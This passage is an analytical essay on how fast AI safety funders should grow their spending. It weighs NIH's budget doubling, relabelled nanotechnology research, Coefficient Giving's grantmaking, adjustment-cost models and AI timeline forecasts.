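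In *Doubling Down*, Bhaven Sampat, an economist who studies medical research, called the effects "mixed, at best." He thought the competition after 2003 was probably bad for innovative research, but acknowledged that it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Part of the difficulty is access to data. Good Science Project reports that NIH rarely lets outsiders use its review scores and records of rejected applications, and can block publication when it does.

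### Nanotechnology and relabelled research

Relabelled projects are harder to detect than weak ones, because the research may be good. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, one of the smaller surges Freeman and Van Reenen mention, shows how relabelling could happen. Federal nanotechnology spending rose from $464 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010. But the initiative had no budget of its own, and these totals were the sum of what each agency counted as nanotechnology.

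The official definition of nanotechnology covered work on structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, which included much existing chemistry, materials science and electronics. A chemist who already studied tiny particles could call the next proposal nanotechnology without changing much in the laboratory. An agency could also raise its reported spending by counting grants it would have made anyway. If half the reported increase came from relabelling, real spending rose by about 155% instead of 309%.

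That half is only an illustration, and the definition shows that relabelling was easy but not how common it was. The relabelled work also replaced an earlier idea of nanotechnology. Eric Drexler had popularised the word in the 1980s for machines that would build things atom by atom, but the federal programme largely ignored that idea and funded research that established scientists considered more realistic. Some people think the new field lost its purpose, while others think the government was right not to fund a fantasy.

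Relabelling is easy in AI safety too. A machine-learning researcher who makes image-recognition systems more reliable can reasonably call this safety work, and many academics already do similar work under other names. If they start calling it AI safety, the field will seem to grow without anyone changing what they do. Funders' totals can also make the field look larger than it is. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million is not all for AI safety.

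New organisations can create a similar illusion by hiring from old ones. If Resolution spends its $160 million mainly on people who already worked in alignment, it will add much less research than it pays for. Moving them could still be worthwhile if they work better together or have more computing power. To measure the field's growth, a funder would need to ask what each new employee would otherwise be doing.

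### Coefficient Giving's claim about value per dollar

The best-known evidence on returns in AI safety is the judgment of Coefficient Giving's technical team, whose grants grew from $40 million to over $140 million in 2025. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) reports that the team thought each dollar had about the same impact as before and that the best grants still made up about the same share of the total.

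If so, Coefficient Giving must have been missing projects in 2024 that were as good as those it funded. If it had simply been working down a ranked list, it would have had to spend the extra $100 million on worse projects.

Another possibility is that better projects came along in the meantime. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who began in 2021 writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the opportunities in technical safety now look significantly better than they did then. If the field is producing more good projects each year, returns to the next funding increase could hold up for longer than if the funder was catching up on projects it had missed, which will eventually run out.

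"About the same" is also consistent with a fall as large as the one NIH saw. If the added $100 million was 14% less valuable per dollar, as the stimulus projects were by citations, the average across all $140 million would fall by only 10%, which no grantmaker could reliably notice. If the added money was half as valuable, the average would fall by 36%, which would be much harder to miss. The claim is therefore decent evidence against a collapse in quality but weak evidence against a modest decline.

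Mendel had reason to be optimistic, because the post was meant to recruit more grantmakers. The post does not explain how the team measured impact. The team was also judging grants from the same year, many of which could hardly have produced results yet, so it must have relied largely on what it expected them to achieve.

Even by looking at results, a funder would need years to tell whether the added projects were weaker. Suppose that nearly all the value comes from one grant in twenty. A funder that makes 40 grants in a year should expect two big successes. If it makes 140 the next year, and the chance of a big success halves, it should expect three or four. The second year would look better even though each grant was worth only half as much on average, and luck could easily raise or lower either year's count enough to hide the change.

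Mendel's best example shows how hard it is to judge success. The researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and Coefficient Giving eventually gave him and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1 million. They then founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove mathematically that software does what it should. Theorem later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its start-up programme. The founders say they probably would not have aimed so high without the grant. But the valuation reflects what investors thought of the business and doesn't measure how much it reduces the risk from AI.

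An outside critic disagreed with Mendel's judgment of the grants, replying that most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers do not understand the hardest parts of alignment well enough to fund the research that specialists in those parts consider useful. If the critic is right, value per dollar might have stayed the same because both years' grants missed the most important work. The critic also thought that hiring one grantmaker with that understanding could roughly double the amount of very well-directed money.

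Outside researchers could avoid some of these problems by rating a random sample of projects from 2024 and 2026 without knowing the year or the funder. They would still disagree about what makes safety research valuable, so the group should include people who think the main funders are wrong. The ratings could at least show whether quality had fallen by each researcher's own standard.

### Why a tiny field may have good projects left over

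AI safety started so small that funders could plausibly have missed many good projects. In this respect, NIH in 1946 is a closer match than NIH in 1998. Sampat's *Taking Stock* describes how NIH began its outside grants programme by taking over 46 wartime contracts. Its budget was $3.4 million in 1946, $81 million in 1955 and $959 million in 1965. It grew by about 42% a year over the first nine years, much faster than in the later doubling.

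People worried about quality then too. In 1955, reviewers asked whether NIH had already outgrown the supply of worthwhile projects. Vannevar Bush, who had run America's wartime research, told Congress in 1963 that if a country spends enough on research, "it will inevitably support the trivial and mediocre." But official reviewers called for more investment in 1958 and 1960, and others concluded emphatically in 1965 that Americans were getting their money's worth. Scientists played a large part in these reviews and had an obvious interest in more funding. Still, NIH grew very fast from a small base without any clear collapse in quality.

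A small field can keep its average returns steady by opening new areas of research, even if returns fall within each area. Suppose four times as much money produces only twice as much value in any one area. If a funder quadruples spending on the areas it already supports, value per dollar halves. If it instead spreads that money evenly over four times as many equally good areas, value per dollar does not change.

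Coefficient Giving's growth in 2025 partly followed the second pattern. Another of its grantmakers says that Mendel's knowledge led to more and better grants for interpretability and theoretical research, and that other promising areas still had no one covering them. Hazell recommended looking for opportunities in areas without strong diminishing returns so far, which implies that some areas might already have them.

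The growth in 2026 looks more like giving one scientist a third or fourth R01. Most of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants above $20 million date from this year, and the funder often encourages existing grantees to expand. NIH's $400,000 figure does not apply to an organisation, which can spread the work among several research leads in a way that a single scientist's laboratory cannot. But an organisation with too few people able to supervise others would still get less from each extra dollar.

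Coefficient Giving already treats some expansion as less valuable, and Muehlhauser gave this as one reason for leaving good groups short of money. The claim that returns had stayed the same predates the 2026 surge and covers $140 million, less than the $160 million grant to Resolution alone.

Faster decisions may also lower the average quality of grants without making the growth a mistake, as in the earlier example of a careful and a quick grantmaker. Hazell said in June that investigations had become less rigorous, but this does not show that the grants got worse, since grantmakers may have cut checks that rarely changed a decision.

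### Newcomers who follow the money

More money can attract people who care less about the field's aims. When AI safety had little money or prestige, few people had reason to join unless they thought the problem mattered. Someone who joins now may just want a well-paid research job. They could still do excellent work, but they have less reason to abandon a project that leads to good publications but does little for safety.

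Deliberate fraud seems to be a smaller problem. Hazell met some grifters in more than two years of grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, but found most applicants fairly honest and well-intentioned. However, those years ended before most of the 2026 money arrived. Someone who is lying is also easier to spot than a sincere researcher who has adjusted a proposal to suit the funder.

Some people in AI safety expect government money to have the worst effects. In a forum discussion about National Science Foundation grants, one commenter argued that government money had derailed nanotechnology and would also distort alignment research. The commenter had spoken to several people in the field who had taken government funding, and thought they all regretted it. The commenter also worried that making research on AI's dangers more prestigious could encourage countries or companies to race to build AI.

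This evidence is thin. The commenter called the argument a very rough outline and did not name the people or explain how the funding had changed their research. Government support might also bring in good academics who would never apply to a small foundation. But the nanotechnology comparison suggests that a large programme may define a young field so broadly that established researchers take most of the money without changing direction.

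Private money can redirect a field too, and Mendel's critic was complaining about a private funder. A private funder can correct such a mistake faster than a federal agency, but it may have less reason to notice if most of the people it hears from want its grants. The funder could check for this by asking applicants what they would work on without the grant, then looking a year later at what the rejected ones did.

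## How a deadline changes the best speed of growth

A funder could avoid many of the problems of a surge by increasing its spending more slowly, which is Freeman and Van Reenen's main advice. They think a government should decide how much research it wants as a share of the economy, then move towards that level in small steps. This is sensible for medical research, which the United States will presumably still want in 2040, but AI safety funders may have much less time.

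### Why slow growth is usually cheaper

Freeman and Van Reenen adapt a model that economists use for investment in factories and machines. Let K(t) be the number of scientists doing research in year t, I(t) the number of newly trained scientists who join that year, and δ the share who leave each year. Then

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ)K(t−1)

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 10% leave each year, so it needs 100 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To double in a single year, it needs 1,100 newcomers. After that it needs only 200 a year to stay at 2,000, so its intake falls by 82%. If the field instead doubles over five years by growing by 200 people a year, its intake rises from 300 to 380 and then falls by only 47%.

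Fast growth also costs more per person. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. Economists often model this with an adjustment cost proportional to the square of the yearly change. Adding 1,000 researchers in one year then costs 1,000², or 1,000,000 units, while adding 200 a year for five years costs 5 × 200², or 200,000 units, a fifth as much.

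However, the slow path has 800 fewer researchers in the first year, 600 fewer in the second, 400 fewer in the third and 200 fewer in the fourth. That adds up to 2,000 lost researcher-years, and how much the loss matters depends on how long the work goes on.

| Years in which the work matters | Researcher-years if all 1,000 start at once | Lost by adding 200 a year | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
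| 20 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 60% |

If adjustment costs were all that mattered, growth could never be too slow, since spreading the same hiring over ten years would halve the cost again. Freeman and Van Reenen admit in an endnote that, apart from ordinary discounting, they ignore any advantage of doing research earlier, such as making later research more productive. They expect such gains to shrink until adjustment costs outweigh them. In their shorter article in Issues in Science and Technology, they allow that sharp increases are sometimes better. They give no example, but a deadline seems a good candidate.

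### What a deadline changes

A deadline doesn't make fast growth cheaper. Suppose that hiring all 1,000 people at once costs an extra $1 million per recruit in disruption, poor hires and supervisors' time. Adjustment then costs $1 billion on the fast path and $200 million on the slow one. Going faster costs $800 million more and gains 2,000 researcher-years, or $400,000 for each one, on top of salaries. That cost per researcher-year is the same whether the deadline is five or 20 years away, and rises to about $490,000 if it is three years away.

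A funder should be willing to pay more for fast growth when the deadline is close. Given 20 years, a field that grew slowly could make up the lost work by employing 133 extra researchers for the last 15, but given three years it could not catch up. Money saved for later is also worth less when little time is left to use it. Ignoring investment returns, a funder with $4 billion can spend $200 million a year for 20 years or about $1.3 billion a year for three.

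The best speed of growth also depends on which costs rise steeply. Freeman and Van Reenen note that a sudden jump would be best if the costs were mostly fixed, though they doubt this is true of a whole research system. In AI safety, renting computing power for ten groups costs about ten times as much as for one, so there is little penalty for expanding it quickly. Supervisors' time is much harder to expand quickly.

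A fixed deadline is too simple, because nobody knows when AI safety research will stop mattering. It might do so because AI has already transformed the world, or because AI systems have taken over the research. Let h be the chance, each year, that the work stops mattering before the next year begins. Research in year t then has an expected value of (1 − h)^(t−1) times its full value, and the slow path loses this share of the total:

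h × [0.8 + 0.6(1 − h) + 0.4(1 − h)² + 0.2(1 − h)³]

| Yearly chance that the work stops mattering | Average years left | Value lost by adding 200 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 4% |
| 5% | 20 | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 18% |
| 20% | 5 | 33% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 45% |
| 50% | 2 | 61% |

Growing gradually loses less when the deadline is uncertain and five years away on average than when it is fixed at five years, because an uncertain deadline might come much later. But if the chance of the deadline arriving is 20% or more each year, a funder that grows gradually still gives up at least a third of what it could have achieved, before counting what it saves in adjustment costs.

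### How long the field may have

Expert opinion on AI timelines does not settle which row of the table to use. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, technology podcaster Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

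Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2024 AI could barely solve school competition problems, but in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Patel thinks the same abilities suit AI research even better. A company can test whether an idea improves training without understanding why it works, so trying thousands of combinations of known ideas could be very productive.

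Two weeks later Patel hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep speeding up its own development for long with a fixed amount of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence that it could is too weak, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040.

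Other forecasts from the same month are closer to Kokotajlo's. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year.

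These forecasts give rough values of h. A 20% chance over about two years is 11% a year, and a 50% chance is 29%. If safety research stopped mattering once such AI arrived, and the yearly chance stayed constant, slow growth would lose 19% of its value on Erdil's estimate and 44% on Kokotajlo's. Erdil's 2040 median implies a lower yearly chance after 2029, so the 19% loss is probably too high. Research might still matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion, when people have to decide whether to trust the AI systems doing the work.

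The philosopher Toby Ord recommends against committing to either short or long timelines. On his website, he describes his view as a very broad range of dates. A funder who accepts this has to plan for both a few years and a few decades.

### What models of optimal spending recommend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to work out how fast AI safety funders should spend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The paper's model has a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

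Each year the funder can save money, spend it on research or spend it on influence over AI developers. With their best guesses filled in, the stock of research R changes at the rate

x^0.3 − 0.03R

where x is yearly spending on research. The second term means that 3% of past research becomes useless each year, much as a share of scientists leaves each year in Freeman and Van Reenen's equation. Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in just under three years. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so preparation has little effect at first, then a large one, then little again. The model also discounts success by 2% a year, mostly for other catastrophes that might make the work pointless.

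With an exponent of 0.3, doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, so spreading a sum evenly over five years produces about three times as much as spending it in one. Despite this advantage of spending slowly, Cook and Corlouer conclude that the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year. They estimate that the field was then spending at most 3%.

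| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

These are approximate averages for 2022 to 2030. Because of the S-shaped curve, the problem's difficulty has opposite effects on the best speed of spending depending on how soon AGI arrives. If the problem is hard and AGI is near, the funder has to spend quickly to make any real difference, but if AGI is far off, it does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

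The gains from choosing the right rate are moderate. If the problem is of medium difficulty and AGI arrives around 2030, the best schedule does about 39% better than spending 4% a year. If the problem is hard and AGI arrives around 2050, it does less than 2% better.

Coefficient Giving's spending rate is now within this range. Its $1 billion for 2026 is about 13% of the $7.9 billion that Good Ventures held in mid-2024. If half of those assets were meant for AI, the rate would be about 25%, close to the model's optimal rate for AGI around 2030. Moskovitz also has wealth outside the foundation, so the true rate could be lower.

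But the percentages are not precise. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook thought about some of them for as little as five minutes. Cook and Corlouer think its biggest weakness is that it barely accounts for research that other people would do anyway. It also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI. They set its starting wealth at $4 billion, a cautious figure based on a guess that roughly 15% of the effective altruism movement's money was meant for AI risk. They put the movement's total at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks after they published. Without his money, 15% of the rest would have been $2.3 billion, and in the model a much poorer funder also spends a smaller share of what it has.

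One early reader thought the general approach suited a funder who controls the whole budget, but found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. Representing several funders who respond to one another would take a different kind of model. Another reader suspected that spending so much more would do harm, perhaps by giving the field a reputation for extravagance.

The model also can't be used to answer Freeman and Van Reenen's objection to surges, because it penalises high spending in any one year but not a sudden jump from the year before, and it leaves out the jobs lost when spending falls. Its results therefore support spending a fortune faster, but they don't show that a field can safely grow sixfold in two years.

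In an earlier model, from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the best strategy is to invest nearly everything until AGI is within a few decades and then spend about 3% a year. The best rate stays below 5% even with aggressive timelines. Part of the difference from Cook and Corlouer's model is probably that this one assigns value to money left over after AGI arrives, while theirs assigns it none. Donors who expect that money to still do good have an additional reason to save.

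The prospect of better research tools is also a reason to wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this trade-off for pauses in AI development. Early safety research protects against more of the AI models that follow, but more of it is out of date by the time any particular model arrives. Later research can use stronger AI. In one scenario, a 12-month pause that shifts research computing to safety works best if it starts when AI can automate coding, cutting the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, to 15%. The result concerns pauses, not grants, but it suggests that waiting for better tools helps only up to a point.

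### Preparing for money that has not arrived

Short timelines are only part of Coefficient Giving's case for hurrying. It also wants the field to be ready for new donors. And it argues that money organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and make plans.

This is closer to Freeman and Van Reenen's advice than it looks. Suppose the field will have the money to employ 2,000 more researchers by 2028. Adding 1,000 in each of the two years before then has half the adjustment cost of adding all 2,000 in the second year. If the field is going to grow anyway, starting early makes the growth smoother. This argument depends on donors providing the money, whereas an argument from short timelines does not.

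Small donors can reason in a similar way. If a group will raise $1 million this year, an extra $100,000 adds 10% to its budget. If it raises $10 million next year, the same donation would add only 1% then. Unless the group can save the money, the donation probably does more good now. A donor who instead expects funding to collapse should keep some money back.

### How much the field can absorb

A field's capacity to absorb money limits how much a funder gains by hurrying. Pierre Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) is one person's scenario of what might happen when donors start giving away wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic. In its base case, yearly funding available for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays level, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028. About $20 billion goes unused between 2028 and 2032, and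 the field cannot absorb the full yearly amount until 2033.

Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, but that total covers more kinds of work than the $0.92 billion estimate, so the estimate isn't necessarily out of date. Chuzeville counts only what he calls strict AI safety, and starts from $220 million for the whole field in 2025. Coefficient Giving counts $351 million of its own commitments that year, including security and fieldbuilding. At most 63% of that $351 million would meet Chuzeville's definition, and probably less, because other funders gave some of the $220 million.

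Payments also lag behind commitments. The table uses the earlier example's assumption that Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion a year from 2026 and pays each grant over two years. It also assumes the field's capacity in the scenario grows at a steady rate between 2025 and 2028.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the field can use in the scenario | $350m | $570m | $920m |
| Coefficient Giving's payments, at most, on the narrower definition | $420m | $630m | $630m |

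After these adjustments, Coefficient Giving's plans are fairly close to the scenario. They may exceed it in 2026 and 2027, particularly once other funders are added, but they don't refute it. Spending the money also doesn't prove that the field can absorb it, because much of it could still go to weak projects, and it will take years to find out whether it did.

The scenario counts new money only from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and leaves out existing funders, who would be competing for the same people and projects. If Coefficient Giving were still paying out $630 million on the narrower definition in 2028, new donors could place only about $290 million of their $6.84 billion.

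If AI transforms the world by the end of 2030, most of this wealth will arrive too late. In the scenario, capacity grows by about half each year between 2028 and 2033. At that rate, the field could use only about a fifth of the money available from 2028 to 2030. Spending now to train people and start organisations could raise that share. Paying for AI agents could also raise it, since their numbers can grow much faster than the number of researchers.

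Chuzeville presents this as a scenario, not a forecast, and invites people to challenge its assumptions. The assumption about capacity deserves the most scrutiny because it determines whether the field has too little money or far too much.

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that people who can work on the problem immediately probably have the most influence if automation comes early. Funders may have more influence if it comes around 2035, because tens of billions of dollars would be very hard to spend well in a year or two. The note also estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case, partly because there is less risk of a few people seizing power.

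Forethought calls the note rough and is not very confident in it. The note dates from January 2026, before most of this year's increase in grants. But it shows why even a funder convinced that AI is close might not spend everything at once. If the next billion dollars would achieve little before 2028, some of it may do more good held back in case AI arrives later.

### What haste costs if AI comes late

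If AI takes 20 years to transform the world, a field that grew for a three-year deadline will face the same kind of halt as NIH did, and possibly a worse one. Suppose a funder has $4 billion and each researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing power. It hires 1,000 researchers immediately and spends $1.5 billion in three years. If it then expects to wait another 17 years, its remaining $2.5 billion can support only about 290 researchers for that long, so it has to cut the field by 71%. Spending evenly from the start would have supported 400 researchers for the whole 20 years.

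Investment returns or new donors could make this cut smaller, and the extra research done in the first three years would still have some value. But the funder has to accept that a large cut is likely if its timelines are wrong, and it should tell the people it hires.

Haste also crowds out work that takes a long time to produce results. Forethought's examples are reaching school and university students, building an AI safety community in China and supporting politicians early in their careers. A funder expecting AI in 2027 would drop most of these. If AI then arrived in 2040, the funder would struggle to make up the lost years, because a politician who could have been a senator by 2038 would have needed help in the 2020s. Training senior researchers has the same problem, since people gain much of the judgement they need by working on long projects.

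The opposite mistake is usually less wasteful. Researchers who join to work on urgent problems gain skills and contacts that remain useful if AI comes later than expected, as Forethought points out. They may still have to change topics.

Individual researchers bear some of the risk whatever the funder believes, as NIH's postdocs did after 2003. An AI safety funder with a three-year horizon may hire someone with 40 years left to work. If that person leaves a doctorate for a two-year grant and the funding then ends, they lose more than the funder does because they have given up a degree.

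Researchers who share the funder's timelines may be happy to take this risk, and those with good technical skills can usually find other work. But the funder benefits from rapid growth and doesn't bear these losses, so it will probably expand the field somewhat too fast unless it covers some of them.

To do that, Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a sum to each grant for a stabilisation fund, which the institution would keep to support researchers when growth stops. For a two-year grant, an extra 10% would cover about two and a half months of running costs, and an extra 25% would cover six months. On $1 billion of grants, the smaller reserve would cost $100 million. That is a lot to set aside if timelines are very short, but it would do much less harm than the lack of planning did to NIH's postdocs when the boom ended in 2004.

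### Choosing between three years and twenty

A funder unsure whether it has three years or 20 could take a middle path, adding 600 researchers at once and then 100 a year for four years. This has 40% of the adjustment cost of hiring all 1,000 immediately, and loses half as much work as adding 200 a year.

The table compares the three paths. It counts adjustment costs as lost research time and shows the remaining work as a share of what 1,000 researchers could do without those costs. Hiring everyone at once loses the equivalent of one year's work per recruit in the lower-cost case and two years' work in the higher-cost case.

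| Path | Three years, cheaper hiring | 20 years, cheaper hiring | Three years, dearer hiring | 20 years, dearer hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at once | 67% | 95% | 33% | 90% |
| 600, then 100 a year | 57% | 93% | 45% | 91% |
| 200 a year | 36% | 89% | 32% | 88% |

Over 20 years the choice of growth path makes little difference, with every path between 88% and 95%. Over three years it matters much more, and the middle path is always close to the best one. A funder that thinks the three-year case is a serious possibility should therefore fund faster growth than Freeman and Van Reenen recommend, but not necessarily the fastest growth possible, because recruits who take two years of other people's time to absorb are a poor investment with only three years left.

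An extension of Cook and Corlouer's model supports the same conclusion. In one example, a funder wrongly certain that AGI was far off could do 40% better by correcting its mistake, compared with 20% for one wrongly certain that AGI was close. Small changes in confidence hardly affected the best schedule, so a funder can act without first settling the argument between Patel and Erdil.

The table leaves out the risk of a later halt, which is the strongest reason for caution. Funders can reduce this risk by increasing spending fastest where it is easiest to stop. A group can cancel rented computing power within weeks, and established researchers can spend a year on an urgent problem and then return to their old jobs. Permanent staff and doctoral places should grow more slowly, with money set aside to support them after the current surge.

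In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected, but he still recommended a balanced mix. Coefficient Giving already divides its work somewhat like this. One team, started by Claire Zabel in 2025, plans for AI that transforms the world within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different possible arrival dates.

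The balance between fast and slow growth should change as evidence comes in. If AI has not automated AI research by the end of 2028, several of the most confident forecasts will have been wrong, and some of the field's largest grants will be coming up for renewal. A funder could decide now how much it would slow growth in that case, and tell its grantees before they hire.
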